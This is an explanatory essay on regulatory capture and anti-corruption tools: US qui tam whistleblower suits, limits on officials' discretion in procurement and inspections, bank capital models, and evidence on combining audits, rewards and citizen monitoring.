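These rewards come from the False Claims Act, which Congress passed in 1863 to stop suppliers from cheating the Union Army. It lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered, a procedure known as qui tam. Mondaq's *Qui Tam Lawsuits Introduce Uncertainty Over Public Authority* recounts that Congress cut back these rights in 1943 after abuses, and the suits nearly disappeared. Congress restored the rights in 1986 after scandals over defense contracts.

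Suppose a billing clerk discovers that a clinic has overcharged Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older and disabled people, by $2 million. The clerk has to hire a lawyer, because whistleblowers can't represent themselves in these cases. The lawyer files the suit under seal, so the government can see it but the clinic and the public can't. This gives the clinic less opportunity to interfere with the investigation.

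The Justice Department has at least 60 days to investigate and can ask the court for more time. Most cases stay sealed for about two years. The department works with the agency that paid the money, interviews witnesses and can demand the clinic's records. It then decides whether to join the case, and does so about a quarter of the time.

If the department joins, it takes the lead. The court can award the government three times its loss, or $6 million here, plus penalties. The clerk's share would be 15% to 25%, or $900,000 to $1.5 million before any penalties. If the department declines, the clerk can continue alone for 25% to 30%, or up to $1.8 million, but this is riskier. According to Mondaq, about 90% of cases between 2009 and mid-2020 settled when the department joined and about 10% when it did not. Some of that difference must be because the department chooses the strongest cases.

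### When the government doesn't want the case

The right to continue alone matters most for resisting capture, because it lets a whistleblower reach a judge even if neither the regulator nor the Justice Department wants to act. By contrast, the SEC's reward program pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties the SEC collects, so a whistleblower gets no reward if the SEC ignores the tip and collects nothing.

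Whistleblowers have won some very large cases that the Justice Department declined to join. In two such cases, they won judgments in fiscal 2025 of $1.6 billion against the drug company Janssen and about $290 million against CVS Caremark, which manages prescription drug benefits. Both defendants have appealed. The department's *Fraud Statistics* show that cases it declined produced 43% of the money from whistleblower suits that year, but only 13% since 1986.

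But the government can stop a case it has declined to join. It let Jackson sue alone over the vaccine trial, then later stepped in and asked the court to dismiss her suit. It argued that her claims lacked merit and conflicted with public health policy, and that the case would burden the FDA and other agencies. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in November 2026. The trial judge had already dismissed an earlier version of her complaint, so the case is not good evidence of capture. But a government captured by an industry could use the same power to protect it. Under a 2023 Supreme Court decision, judges should refuse such a request only in the most exceptional cases.

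The government has good reason to keep some control, because a company can tempt a whistleblower too. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) describes a 1994 ruling in which the federal appeals court for the western states stopped the Justice Department from vetoing settlements in cases it had not joined. After the ruling, a company could offer a whistleblower a larger settlement in return for a broad release from other claims that the government might have brought. A government veto prevents that deal but gives a captured government another way to weaken a case. I don't see a way to remove both risks, and US law mostly accepts the risk of a captured government.

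### Do higher rewards bring better cases?

Dey and colleagues used that ruling and two others to test what happens when rewards rise. A 2002 decision let whistleblowers claim more than the amount in their original complaint, and a 2007 decision allowed penalties far larger than the government's loss. Each ruling applied only to the courts in one region, so the researchers could compare those courts with others before and after the ruling. Their data covered 5,138 suits filed between 1994 and 2012.

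Courts covered by the rulings received 6.9% more suits. The Justice Department investigated the average suit for 36.5% longer, the share of cases it joined rose by 3.2%, and the share that settled rose by 3%. Both shares should have fallen if rewards had brought the flood of worthless claims that critics predict.

The evidence on quality is somewhat weaker than it looks. Investigations may have taken longer partly because there were more suits to investigate. Dey and colleagues also point out that the 1994 ruling gave the department a reason to join more cases, because joining was now the only way to police a bad settlement. The rise in settlements is harder to attribute to other causes, although larger possible penalties could also have made companies more willing to settle.

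Whistleblowers did better afterwards than Dyck's figures suggest, but many still suffered. In their lawsuits, more than a third of employees said the company had fired them, and only 21% reported no retaliation. Dey and colleagues compared whistleblowers with coworkers of the same sex and similar age who had held similar jobs. The whistleblowers' annual income was $5,500 to $6,500 lower, even ten years later, though the study estimated income only roughly, using the median for each person's neighborhood.

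The average whistleblower could expect a reward of about $140,000, enough to cover a loss of $6,500 a year for more than 21 years. But fewer than 30% of the suits settled, so most whistleblowers took the risk and received nothing. The sample left out about 2,500 suits that were still sealed, including some in which the whistleblower still worked for the company.

### Does the fraud stop?

A reward program could recover a lot of money without discouraging anyone from cheating. In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, Leder-Luis (2023) tested whether whistleblower suits deter fraud, using four groups of successful Medicare cases that covered dozens of suits against hundreds of defendants. He used spending on similar treatments that the suits did not affect to estimate what Medicare would have spent on the treatments in question without the suits.

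The settlements came to $1.9 billion, while Medicare's spending fell by an estimated $18.9 billion over the five years after the suits began. To reach this estimate, Leder-Luis subtracted any increase in spending on substitute treatments, but he did not include any effect on other kinds of fraud. He also checked patients' health in one of the four groups and found no sign that it had suffered.

Federal agencies and courts spent less than $108.5 million on whistleblower cases in 2018. This isn't directly comparable to the $18.9 billion in savings, because the savings cover five years of four unusually successful groups of cases, while the cost covers one year of all cases. The cost also excludes what companies spend on lawyers. Still, the savings are so much larger that the program very likely pays for itself.

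The totals have since grown, and the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* reports a record year, with more than $5.3 billion of the total coming from whistleblower suits. But the government has not yet collected all of this money. *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025*, from TAF Coalition, a group that supports whistleblowers, notes that much of the money from cases the government declined to join is from judgments under appeal, including those against Janssen and CVS Caremark.

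Whistleblowers also filed a record 1,297 new suits, up from 980 the year before, and some of them were not insiders. According to TAF Coalition, the department appears to believe that "data miners" are driving the increase by using AI to search public records for signs of fraud. Data miners can help find overbilling, but they lack the private knowledge that makes an employee useful against a captured regulator.

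### The case against rewards

Most qui tam suits fail, and even a failed suit can take a company and the government years of work. Leder-Luis explains that whistleblowers might file too many suits because they weigh their share of the money against their own costs and ignore the costs to courts and defendants. They might also file too few, because nobody pays them for the future fraud that a suit prevents. The evidence from Medicare suggests that filing too few is the larger problem, at least for the biggest cases.

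The law deters some opportunists by barring copies of existing suits and limiting suits based on facts that are already public. The bar on copies also discourages an insider from letting a fraud grow to increase the reward, since a colleague might sue first.

Companies also complain that rewards encourage employees to go straight to the government when the company could have fixed the problem itself. Dey and colleagues found that higher rewards did not reduce the share of whistleblowers who had first raised the issue internally. The finding is incomplete because they could not observe employees who complained internally and never sued. According to the lawsuits, the company ignored the internal complaint in most cases, opened an investigation in only 6%, and tried to cover up the problem in 10%.

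### Europe protects without paying

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive (2019) relies on protecting whistleblowers and giving them channels for reporting. Companies with at least 50 workers must set up internal channels for reporting breaches, and governments must provide external ones. The directive encourages people to report internally first but lets them go directly to the authorities. If an employer punishes someone who reported a breach, the employer has to prove that the punishment had another cause. This should help employees who were fired for reporting but can't prove it.

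The directive doesn't require governments to pay rewards. A European employee can report to an authority and, under some conditions, go public if the authority does nothing. But the directive has no equivalent of qui tam, so it gives the employee no right to take over the authority's case and prosecute the company. The directive therefore offers less help when the authority is unwilling to act.

The European approach might still persuade more people to speak up in fields where a reward is hard to calculate. A qui tam reward is a share of the money recovered, but an employee who reports an unsafe product may save lives without recovering any money. There is too little evidence to say how well the European approach works. The results from US health care suggest that money matters, but they come from a country with different courts and weaker job security, and they don't test Europe's protections.

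### The attack on qui tam

American companies facing qui tam suits have increasingly argued that the procedure itself violates Article II of the Constitution, which deals with the president. Their first argument is that whistleblowers who sue for the government are federal officers, whom the president or another authorized official must appoint. The second is that suing for the government is an executive power that belongs to the president alone. The third is that the president must ensure that the laws are faithfully carried out, and can't do so without enough control over the people enforcing them.

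In September 2024 a federal judge in Florida accepted the first argument and dismissed a case brought by Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor, ruling that she had not been properly appointed. Zafirov had accused her employer and related companies of giving Medicare false diagnoses to increase their payments. She had pursued the case alone for years after the Justice Department declined to join.

On September 1, 2026, an appeals court reversed that decision. The court explained that an officer must hold a continuing position (*Clarissa Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC*, 2026, available from LAW.co). A whistleblower's role ends with the case, brings at most a single payment and can't pass to a successor. By contrast, when an independent counsel resigned, the replacement took over the same investigation.

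The court sent the other two arguments back to the Florida judge. They may be harder to answer, because in *Trump v. Slaughter* the Supreme Court had just counted suing in federal court among the executive powers that the president must control. Zafirov's supporters can reply that the government can dismiss a whistleblower's suit, and that Congress has used similar procedures since the country's founding. Mintz's *Qui Tam Quandaries* reports that the Justice Department came to rely on that history in 2025, after the change of administration. The department conceded that qui tam would raise "substantial questions" if it were new.

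Every federal appeals court that has decided the issue has upheld qui tam, but Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA’s Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) notes that three Supreme Court justices have shown interest in hearing a challenge. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. ex rel. Taylor v. Healthcare Associates of Texas LLC*, a brief from the country's main business lobby, asks a court to strike down qui tam on all three grounds. If the challengers win, the government could still pay for tips, but whistleblowers could no longer pursue a case themselves when the government refused to act.

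### When the conduct is legal

Even if qui tam survives, it covers only false claims that cost the government money. If the factory in the first section ran without its filter, it would be breaking the law, but an employee could not bring a qui tam suit unless the factory had also cheated the government out of money. Otherwise, the employee would have to report the violation to an environmental regulator, which might be captured.

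Laws that protect whistleblowers are usually broader, but most still apply only if a law was broken, or if the whistleblower at least reasonably believed one was. An insider may know that a company wrote a weak rule for a friendly agency, or that an official went easy on a future employer. Often neither is illegal, so an insider who reports it may have no protection, although some newer AI laws also protect warnings about serious danger.

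The press can publish a story about legal conduct without the SEC or a court agreeing that it matters. But journalists in Dyck's study mostly exposed the biggest frauds, probably because a scoop about a famous company does more for their careers. A technical rule that quietly favors an industry is unlikely to interest them unless something goes badly wrong.

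## Does reducing officials' discretion help?

Whistleblowers and auditors mostly catch favors after officials have done them. Reducing discretion is meant to leave officials with fewer favors to sell.

The best-known version of this idea comes from the economist Robert Klitgaard, who wrote in his 1988 book *Controlling Corruption* that corruption equals monopoly plus discretion minus accountability. If one official issues all of a city's building permits, decides alone who deserves one and never has to explain a refusal, that official can demand a large bribe for each permit. If the city instead has to grant a permit to anyone who meets three published conditions, builders who meet them have much less reason to pay. In the inequality from the first section, the fixed rule lowers *G*, the amount a firm gains from an official's favor.

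Nobody can calculate the formula because monopoly, discretion and accountability have no common unit. Klitgaard restated it in an IMF article (1998) and applied it to private firms and nonprofits as well as governments. The Global Anticorruption Blog calls it misleading. Its main gap for regulation is that it treats discretion only as a source of corruption. Honest officials also use discretion to do their jobs better, and a rule that limits discretion restricts them too.

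### Hungary and Italy relax their purchasing rules

Most of the evidence on discretion comes from government purchasing. Many governments require an open auction, in which any qualified firm can bid, only for contracts above a certain value. Below that threshold, officials can choose which firms to invite. When a government raises the threshold, researchers can see how officials use the added discretion.

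In 2011 Hungary let public bodies skip open auctions for contracts expected to be worth less than 25 million forints (about $90,000), as long as they invited at least three firms to bid. *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement* (Szucs, 2024) found that this discretion raised prices, led buyers to choose less productive firms and benefited firms connected to the governing party. An earlier version, *Discretion and Corruption in Public Procurement* (2017), estimated that prices rose by 6% to 8% and the winners' productivity fell by 10% to 12%.

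These estimates are smaller than the raw differences. Firms that won contracts just below the threshold were about 32% less productive than those that won just above it, but part of that gap arose because the buyers keenest to avoid auctions tended to be those who would have ended up with weak firms anyway. Szucs used a statistical model to remove that effect. His simulations suggest that the best policy would have been to lower the threshold to roughly a quarter to a third of its actual level, rather than to abolish discretion altogether. Buyers who wanted to avoid an auction would then have to make their contracts smaller. Since these buyers tend to end up with weak firms, less public money would go to such firms, and that benefit would outweigh the harm from discretion.

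Italy also relaxed its rules in 2011, raising the limit for negotiated public works contracts from €500,000 to €1 million. *Discretion and Supplier Selection in Public Procurement* (Baltrunaite, Giorgiantonio and colleagues, 2018) compares municipal contracts above and below the old limit, before and after the change. The share of contracts won by firms with a current or former local politician among their managers or shareholders rose by 3.6 percentage points, a large increase relative to the average of about 8%. Labor productivity among winning firms fell by about 9%.

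The average number of bidders fell by 13, from a typical 42. But the losing bidders were about as productive and well connected as before, so officials were mainly choosing differently among similar firms.

Nearly all the damage from this discretion occurred in municipalities with weak institutions. Baltrunaite and colleagues judged the strength of institutions by corruption risk, the education of politicians and officials, and how much the municipality had published about its contracts.

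This study is more relevant to regulatory capture than most anti-corruption research, because politicians can often legally own shares in a firm. Italian law bars mayors and council members from owning or running a firm that wins a contract from their own municipality, but it allows many other connections between politicians and firms.

### When discretion does little harm

A much larger Italian study is more favorable to discretion. *Rules, Discretion, and Corruption in Procurement* (Decarolis, Fisman and colleagues, 2020) examined more than 200,000 auctions of contracts for buildings and roads between 2000 and 2016. It used a confidential list of people whom Italy's domestic security agency suspected of corruption, and counted a firm as suspect if any of its owners or top employees were on the list. Suspect firms won 17% of the contracts.

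Suspect firms were no more likely to win negotiated contracts than open auctions, as long as officials invited as many bidders as the law required. When officials invited too few, suspect firms were 1.9 percentage points more likely to win. This suggests that competition can limit much of the risk even when officials choose who competes.

Italy had expanded negotiated contracts from 10% of the total in 2006 to 60% in 2012. Officials invited enough bidders in 83% of them. Decarolis and colleagues estimate that the expansion increased the number of contracts going to suspect firms by only 0.05%, while delays fell by 14%. These are correlations, although the researchers could compare contracts from the same public body in the same year.

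The two Italian studies disagree less than they seem to, because they measure different things. If a firm with a council member on its board won contracts it did not deserve, but nobody suspected a crime, Decarolis and colleagues would miss the favoritism, while Baltrunaite and colleagues would count it. The study by Baltrunaite and colleagues, the less optimistic of the two, is therefore probably the better guide to capture by lawful influence.

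Decarolis and colleagues also found that officials under suspicion were 2.9 percentage points more likely than others to use the riskier procedures. But these procedures were 1.9 points less common in places with at least one suspect official, perhaps because honest superiors had limited discretion where it was most dangerous.

Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo (2018), in *The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance*, found that officials' discretion in Italian procurement made the same firm more likely to win repeatedly, but did not worsen the measured outcomes and may have improved them. A firm could win repeatedly because the official favors it or because it did good work last time. An open auction prevents the official from choosing a firm for either reason.

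Even a rule that limits corruption may transfer power to whoever enforces it. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best, Khan and Prat, 2021) reports an experiment with 600 purchasing officers in Punjab, Pakistan. The officers bought everyday goods for public offices and needed a separate government monitor to approve their purchases. Giving some officers more freedom from the monitor lowered prices by 9%, with no loss of quality.

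The gains were larger where the monitor tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Under the old system, the monitor could delay a supplier's payment for months, so the rules left the monitor with plenty of discretion. Paying officers for good performance worked only where the monitor did not cause delays. Giving officers more autonomy therefore makes sense when the monitor is a bigger problem than the officer, but it could easily backfire when the officer is the corrupt one.

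### Who should decide where inspectors go?

Unlike purchasing officials, who spend public money, regulators mostly decide whom to investigate and punish. The best test of regulators' discretion comes from Gujarat, where the state's pollution regulator took part in a second trial alongside the one on private auditors.

The trial covered 960 factories. The regulator had too few staff and inspected factories far less often than government rules required. For half of the factories, the researchers paid for enough extra inspections to bring each of them up to the required minimum. They assigned these inspections at random, so officials could not choose where to send them.

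Inspections more than doubled, and so did citations for breaking pollution limits. But compliance rose by only 4 percentage points, according to Duflo and colleagues' 2014 draft, and even that could have been chance. Average pollution did not fall significantly. These results can't be explained by officials ignoring the extra reports. According to the study's supplement, the officials who decided on penalties did not know which inspections belonged to the trial, and they treated both groups of factories alike.

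As in the audit trial, the regulator reserved severe penalties for the worst polluters. The extra inspections, which were random, found few of these factories, and the regulator's own staff were much better at finding them. In the published version, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo and colleagues estimate that half of the factories would normally get fewer than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might get ten. They used the trial to build a model of these choices. In its simulations, inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

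The threefold advantage is therefore a model's estimate for a regulator that was trying to find the worst polluters. Duflo and colleagues describe the regulator's information as poor, and the advantage would be larger if that information were better. It would be smaller if officials were protecting their friends.

### How much capture would it take for random inspections to win?

Suppose an agency can carry out 90 inspections. If a competent, honest official chooses the factories, each inspection removes 3 units of pollution, for a total of 270. If a lottery chooses them, each removes 1 unit, for a total of 90. Now suppose captured officials waste a share *w* of the inspections they assign by sending inspectors to clean factories instead of dirty ones with influential owners. The officials' total falls to 270 × (1 − *w*), which is still higher than the lottery's as long as *w* is below two-thirds.

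The result depends heavily on chosen inspections being three times as good as random ones. If they were only twice as good, the break-even point would fall to one-half.

The calculation is also too kind to discretion, because it assumes that capture wastes good and bad inspections equally. The dirtiest factories have the most to gain from keeping inspectors away. Suppose 30 of the 90 chosen inspections are at the dirtiest factories and remove 7 units each, while the other 60 remove 1 unit each. The total is still 270. If the owners of the dirtiest factories can buy off those 30 inspections, only 60 units remain, which is fewer than the lottery would achieve. In this case, wasting one-third of the inspections is enough to make random ones better. (The lottery has its own weakness, since an owner can still bribe the inspector who turns up.)

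An agency can check whether its staff are avoiding the worst offenders by assigning a small share of inspections at random and comparing the results with those of the inspections staff choose. In Gujarat, the random inspections found fewer extreme polluters than the ones staff chose, which is good evidence that the regulator was not systematically avoiding them. If the random inspections had found more, that would have been a reason to investigate why staff were missing the worst factories.

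A formula can sometimes replace both the lottery and the official. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* used machine learning to predict where inspections by the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, would do the most good. It estimates that OSHA could prevent 66% more injuries at the workplaces it inspects, at no extra cost. This estimate also comes from a simulation, and firms might learn to appear safe in the data the formula uses. But an official who wanted to protect a particular firm would have to override the formula, which would leave a record.

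### How officials get around rules

The Hungarian and Italian thresholds were meant to limit discretion to small contracts, but officials could influence which contracts counted as small. After Hungary introduced its threshold, the number of contracts just below 25 million forints jumped, and the number above it fell. Buyers were setting the expected value low enough to avoid an auction. They were willing to give up more of a contract's value to do this when a politically connected firm was taking part, which suggests that at least some of them wanted to do the firm a favor. Officials in some US agencies similarly kept their pay just below the level at which restrictions on later jobs would apply.

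Contracts also clustered below Italy's €500,000 limit. Baltrunaite and colleagues think many officials may simply have wanted to avoid paperwork. Their results were similar when they excluded contracts close to the limit. Decarolis and colleagues did not detect such clustering in their own Italian data.

Fixed rules can also conflict with each other. Chile's government wanted officials to use auctions, and its national audit agency checked whether they followed the purchasing rules. *Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2023) shows that these audits pushed officials away from auctions. The agency used a secret score to help decide which public bodies to audit. Bodies just above a cutoff in the score were 16 to 19 percentage points more likely to be audited than otherwise similar bodies just below it. They then spent 7 to 9 percentage points less of their purchasing budget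 through auctions, and spent that share on contracts awarded directly to a supplier instead.

The reason is the audit checklist, which contained 53 possible checks for an auction but only 4 to 7 for a direct contract. In a sample of audits that recorded every check, auctions underwent more than twice as many checks as comparable direct contracts, and auditors found twice as many violations. An official who made honest mistakes at the same rate in both would therefore look worse after running an auction. Formal penalties were fairly rare, but officials also worried about their careers and reputations.

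Officials still had to justify each direct contract with one of 21 reasons listed in Chile's rules. For more than half of the increase in direct contracts, they claimed an emergency. Such claims are hard to disprove afterwards, partly because an official can make almost any purchase urgent by waiting long enough. Most of the auctions that direct contracts replaced had attracted more than three bidders, while most of those direct contracts required only one quote.

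Chile's audit agency had been counting violations of the rules, and officials could reduce the count most easily by using a procedure with fewer rules. Gerardino and colleagues can therefore explain their findings without corruption, which is relatively low in Chile. Their proposed remedies include making the same number of checks on each kind of contract, examining officials' reasons for avoiding an auction more closely, and punishing minor errors in auctions less severely.

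### When the industry writes the rule

A fixed rule also does nothing to prevent capture if the industry wrote it. The Texas truck limits discussed in the first section left inspectors almost no discretion, and they were stricter for trucks that competed with the railroads. If Stigler was right that the railroads had obtained these limits, even an honest inspector served the railroads' interests by enforcing them.

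A firm may also gain from a complicated rule that it can interpret for itself. Bank capital rules are an example. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners and can absorb losses, so a bank with too little may fail in a crisis. Regulators can require capital equal to a fixed share of everything the bank owns, or make the requirement depend on risk.

Basel II, a 2004 international agreement, let large banks use their own models to estimate that risk, with their supervisors' approval. Suppose a bank has $100 billion in assets and must hold capital equal to 8% of its risk-adjusted assets. It needs $4 billion of capital if its models count the average dollar of assets as 50 cents, but only $2 billion if they count it as 25 cents. A supervisor who thinks the second figure is too low has to find the error in a complex model, using data that mostly come from the bank.

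Banks appear to have exploited this. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, found that German banks systematically understated risk when they used their own models, and did so more when they had more to gain.

A simple ratio of 3% would require the same bank to hold $3 billion, whatever risk its models estimated. The ratio is easier to enforce, but it treats a safe government bond and a risky property loan as equally dangerous. Because banks have to hold the same capital against both, they have a reason to choose the risky loan, which pays more. Regulators added a simple ratio after the 2008 financial crisis but kept the risk-based rules.

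Banks can lobby for a low ratio just as they can lobby for permissive models. But journalists and rival experts can argue about a cut from 4% to 3%, while a bank can achieve the same reduction through hundreds of modeling choices that outsiders never see. Simple rules therefore make an industry's influence easier to notice, even if they do not prevent it.

### Which decisions should a rule settle?

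The case for a fixed rule is strongest when the relevant fact is easy to check and hard for the firm to change. Rules about when a regulator must act can often rely on such facts. For example, a rule could require an investigation whenever a factory's pollution exceeds five times the legal limit or a worker dies. Without such a rule, a captured official could help a firm just by not opening a case.

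Deadlines help prevent the same kind of favor. If the regulator has to announce a decision within 60 days, a friendly official can't delay the case until people lose interest. If inspection results are published automatically, officials also can't spare a firm embarrassment by withholding them.

Rules that remove officials' discretion also give honest officials some protection against retaliation. It is harder to punish an inspector for investigating a powerful company when the rules required the investigation. But a legislature under the industry's influence can remove this protection by changing the rules.

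Officials need judgment to decide where to look, how serious an unfamiliar danger is and what would fix it. Nobody can list every dangerous practice in advance, and a firm that knows the list can design its practices to fall outside it. Fixed rules and judgment can apply to different steps of the same case. For example, a fixed trigger can start a review of a factory, a bank or an AI model, and experts can then decide whether to halt the activity under review.

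Most rules also need exceptions, and an official who wants to do a favor will look for one, as Chile's emergency contracts show. Officials who use an exception should have to publish their reasons, and auditors should check those reasons before they look for missing paperwork. In Hungary and Italy, sending a random share of the contracts just below the threshold to open auction would also help, because officials would gain less by setting a contract's value just under it.

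## Do the tools work better together than alone?

A rule with exceptions needs an auditor to check the exceptions, and the auditor needs someone to act on the report. Many reformers therefore recommend layering, or using several tools at once so that one can catch what another misses. Layering costs more than using a single tool, however, and its benefit depends on how the tools fit together.

### Backups and chains

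Some tools back each other up. Suppose an inspector, a journalist and an employee each have a 30% chance of discovering that a factory has switched off its filter, and that one person's chance does not depend on the others'. All three will miss it 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), so together they catch it 66% of the time. The second person adds 21 percentage points and the third adds 15. A fourth would add only 10, because fewer cases are left to catch.

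Other tools work in sequence, and each depends on the next. Suppose 60% of the factory's violations become public, an agency investigates half of those, and half of the investigations end in a penalty. The chance that a violation is penalized is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 15%. Making every violation public would raise it to only 25%. Raising the other two rates from 50% to 70% instead would raise it to 29%.

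Adding more checks to catch violations does not fix weak investigation or punishment later on. If three checks together catch 66% of violations, but only half of those are investigated and only half of the investigations lead to a penalty, 16% of violations are punished. Adding a second route to punishment might help more. If a whistleblower who can sue without the government's help also has a 15% chance of getting the factory punished, at least one of the two routes will succeed 28% of the time.

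### What 29 randomized studies found

The most thorough evidence on combinations comes from a review for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of social policy. *Public sector reforms and their impact on the level of corruption* (Mugellini, Della Bella and colleagues, 2021) pooled 29 randomized studies from 16 countries. Twenty-five were laboratory experiments, mostly bribery or embezzlement games, and only four took place in the field.

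The review puts all the results on a common scale that works roughly like a correlation, where zero means no effect and −1 is the strongest possible reduction in corruption. The average effect was between −0.07 and −0.09, depending on the statistical model. In the main regression, the effect was 0.134 stronger in experiments that used more than one measure than in those that used only one (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.24). This advantage was 0.239 in a second model and 0.146 when only laboratory studies were included. Combining measures thus added more than the average effect, though both are small on this scale.

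The advantage of combining tools appeared in every regression. The review's other main finding, that monitoring and punishment work better than ethics training and organizational change, was less consistent, because the difference was 0.113 in the main regression but very close to zero in the second model.

Some individual experiments show why combining tools might help. In a bribery game that Banerjee and Mitra ran with students in India, a low chance of detection with a high fine reduced both the number and the size of the bribes that players demanded. A high chance of detection with a low fine reduced neither, because the fine was too low for the better detection to matter.

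Brazil's audits seem to have had the same problem outside the laboratory. The extra audits in Zamboni and Litschig's experiment reduced corruption in purchasing but had no effect on the quality of local health care. They think this is because purchasing leaves a paper trail and corruption in it can lead to fines or prison, while it is hard to prove that an official is responsible for poor health care, and the worst penalty is losing the job.

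Leniency also seems to depend on other measures. A leniency policy promises not to punish people who report a corrupt deal they took part in. In a game with two firms competing for a contract, Christöfl and colleagues found that leniency worked better when audits were likely. This makes sense, because a firm that never expects an audit gains nothing by confessing. Abbink and Wu found that rewarding people who reported themselves had no significant effect alone but looked promising when combined with staff rotation. Engel and colleagues found that leniency made bribery more likely in their experiment.

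In an experiment, Abbink and colleagues gave immunity to people who had paid a bribe that an official demanded. More of them reported the bribe, and officials demanded fewer bribes, but the effect was much weaker when officials could retaliate. Immunity therefore needs to be combined with protection from retaliation.

The advantage of 0.134 deserves less confidence than these individual results. About 92% of the variation between the results reflects real differences rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to what any particular combination would do. The experiments were not randomly assigned to combine measures, so the ones that did may have differed in other ways. The regression adjusts for nine other characteristics, which is a lot for 29 studies. Mugellini and colleagues write that their main limitation is that most of the studies tested several measures at once, or tested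 one measure only under special conditions, which makes them hard to compare.

The review also excludes corruption in lawmaking and policymaking, because Mugellini and colleagues consider its mechanisms different and more complex. The review therefore has no evidence on cases where an industry gets the filter requirement repealed.

### Tools that depend on each other

A crackdown on corruption in the public hospitals of Buenos Aires shows how pay and audits can interact. *The Role of Wages and Auditing during a Crackdown on Corruption* (Di Tella and Schargrodsky, 2003) tracked what the hospitals paid for basic supplies in 1996 and 1997. Prices fell by 15% in the first nine months of the crackdown, then rose again but stayed 10% below their level before it began. Higher wages made no difference in the first phase, when officials could expect the most intense auditing. Later, when auditing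 was less intense, higher wages were associated with lower prices.

The inequality from the first section predicts this pattern. A better-paid official loses more if caught (a higher *s*), but this has no effect if nobody is looking. If auditors check everything, even a badly paid official has reason to behave, so wages matter most when auditing is moderate. Mugellini and colleagues left this study out of their review because it was not a randomized trial. Four of the laboratory studies they did include found that higher wages alone made officials much less corruptible, while others found no reliable effect.

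In Uganda, Björkman Nyqvist and colleagues tested two ways of getting communities to monitor their local health clinics. In some communities, villagers met with clinic staff to agree on improvements. These meetings achieved little because the villagers could complain but lacked the facts they needed. Other communities held the same kind of meetings but first received data on how their clinic was performing. According to Mugellini and colleagues, this led to large and lasting improvements in both services and health.

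Serra (2012), in *Combining Top-Down and Bottom-Up Accountability*, found that combining audits with citizen reports was highly effective at curbing bribery, a benefit that is harder to explain. In her laboratory experiment, participants played officials who could demand bribes from citizens. One group faced no monitoring, and a second faced ordinary audits with a low probability. In a third group, citizens could report a corrupt official, and a report led to an audit with the same low probability. According to the 2008 version of the paper, ordinary auditing may achieve little by itself, especially where institutions are weak.

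This is surprising because officials in the third group were no more likely to be punished than those in the second, and probably less likely, since a citizen had to report them first. Officials may have disliked the thought of a particular person denouncing them, or may have overestimated how many people would do it. Either way, the result might not apply to capture. People harmed by a weak regulation seldom meet the official who weakened it, and many never learn that it was weakened.

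Evidence from Poland suggests that punishment and ethical guidance also work better together. Polish civil servants have a disciplinary code, with penalties from a reprimand to dismissal, and a separate code of ethics, which lists six principles and has no penalties of its own. Meyer-Sahling and Mikkelsen (2020), in *Codes of Ethics, Disciplinary Codes, and the Effectiveness of Anti-Corruption Frameworks*, used a 2011 survey that asked ministry staff whether their ministry applied each code and whether they had heard rumors of kickbacks there. Neither code by itself had a statistically significant link with rumors. But the more staff believed that their ministry applied one code, the more strongly the other was associated with fewer rumors.

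Meyer-Sahling and Mikkelsen suggest that a disciplinary code tells people what is forbidden, while a code of ethics discourages conduct that is only just allowed. If they are right, a code of ethics could help limit lawful favors, which no disciplinary code forbids. But rumors are a poor measure of corruption, and a well-run ministry might both apply its codes and have less corruption without one causing the other. The response rate may also have been as low as 9%.

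### School meals in Colombia

Few experiments have tested a combination of tools against powerful firms. In March 2016 a teacher in Colombia secretly filmed the making of a promotional video for the national school meals program. The promotional video showed smiling children with full plates, but there was only one full plate, which went from child to child. The children's actual snack was much smaller.

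The program had many of the features that make capture likely. A few firms supplied most of the meals in each region, and they tended to have good political connections. The regional governments that hired these firms were also supposed to supervise them. Each family lost only a little food, so no single family had much reason to fight. A missing portion also left no evidence after lunch.

In *Transparency and grand corruption*, Keefer and Roseth (2024) tested two measures together at about half of 208 schools in two regions. University students checked the food roughly once a week for a semester. The project also texted about 13,000 families to tell them what their children should be getting and how to complain. Neither measure had legal force.

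*Frenando la gran corrupción en la contratación de servicios públicos* (2021), a Spanish working paper, reports that on the students' first visits in October, the meals matched the contracted menus 42% of the time. When the comparison schools got their first visits in December, their meals already matched 53% of the time. By the last visits, both groups were close to 60%. The same firms supplied both groups, and they seem to have improved their service everywhere once they noticed that someone was checking.

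The effect is hard to measure because no school was completely unaffected, and something else might have improved the meals between October and December. Keefer and Roseth also chose their statistical tests after learning how the firms behaved, so they call the study a pilot and its results preliminary. However, schools that had received many visits did better on their last visit than the comparison schools did on their first, only about two weeks earlier, which is some evidence that the improvement was not just a matter of time.

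The students had no power to punish the firms, which had political friends. Keefer and Roseth think the firms worried about the students anyway because they were afraid of the national prosecutors, who had punished meal suppliers before. The firms' influence was mostly regional. The prosecutors could not look into every complaint, but a semester of systematic records from the students might have persuaded them to open a case.

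It is less clear whether the parents added anything. Parents at schools that got the visits and messages were more likely to join the committees that oversee the meals. But every one of these schools got both, so the trial can't separate their effects. The trial of auditors in Gujarat had the same limitation.

### Citizens and the state

A 2015 article by the political scientist Jonathan Fox, *Social Accountability: What Does the Evidence Really Say?*, offers a general explanation for results like Colombia's. It argues that reviewers reached confusing conclusions about citizen monitoring because they lumped together two approaches. A "tactical" project uses one tool in one place, usually giving people information in the hope that they will act on it. A "strategic" project uses several tools, helps citizens organize ("voice"), and joins their efforts to reforms that make the state more able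 to respond ("teeth"). Fox found that tactical projects often disappoint and that strategic ones look more promising.

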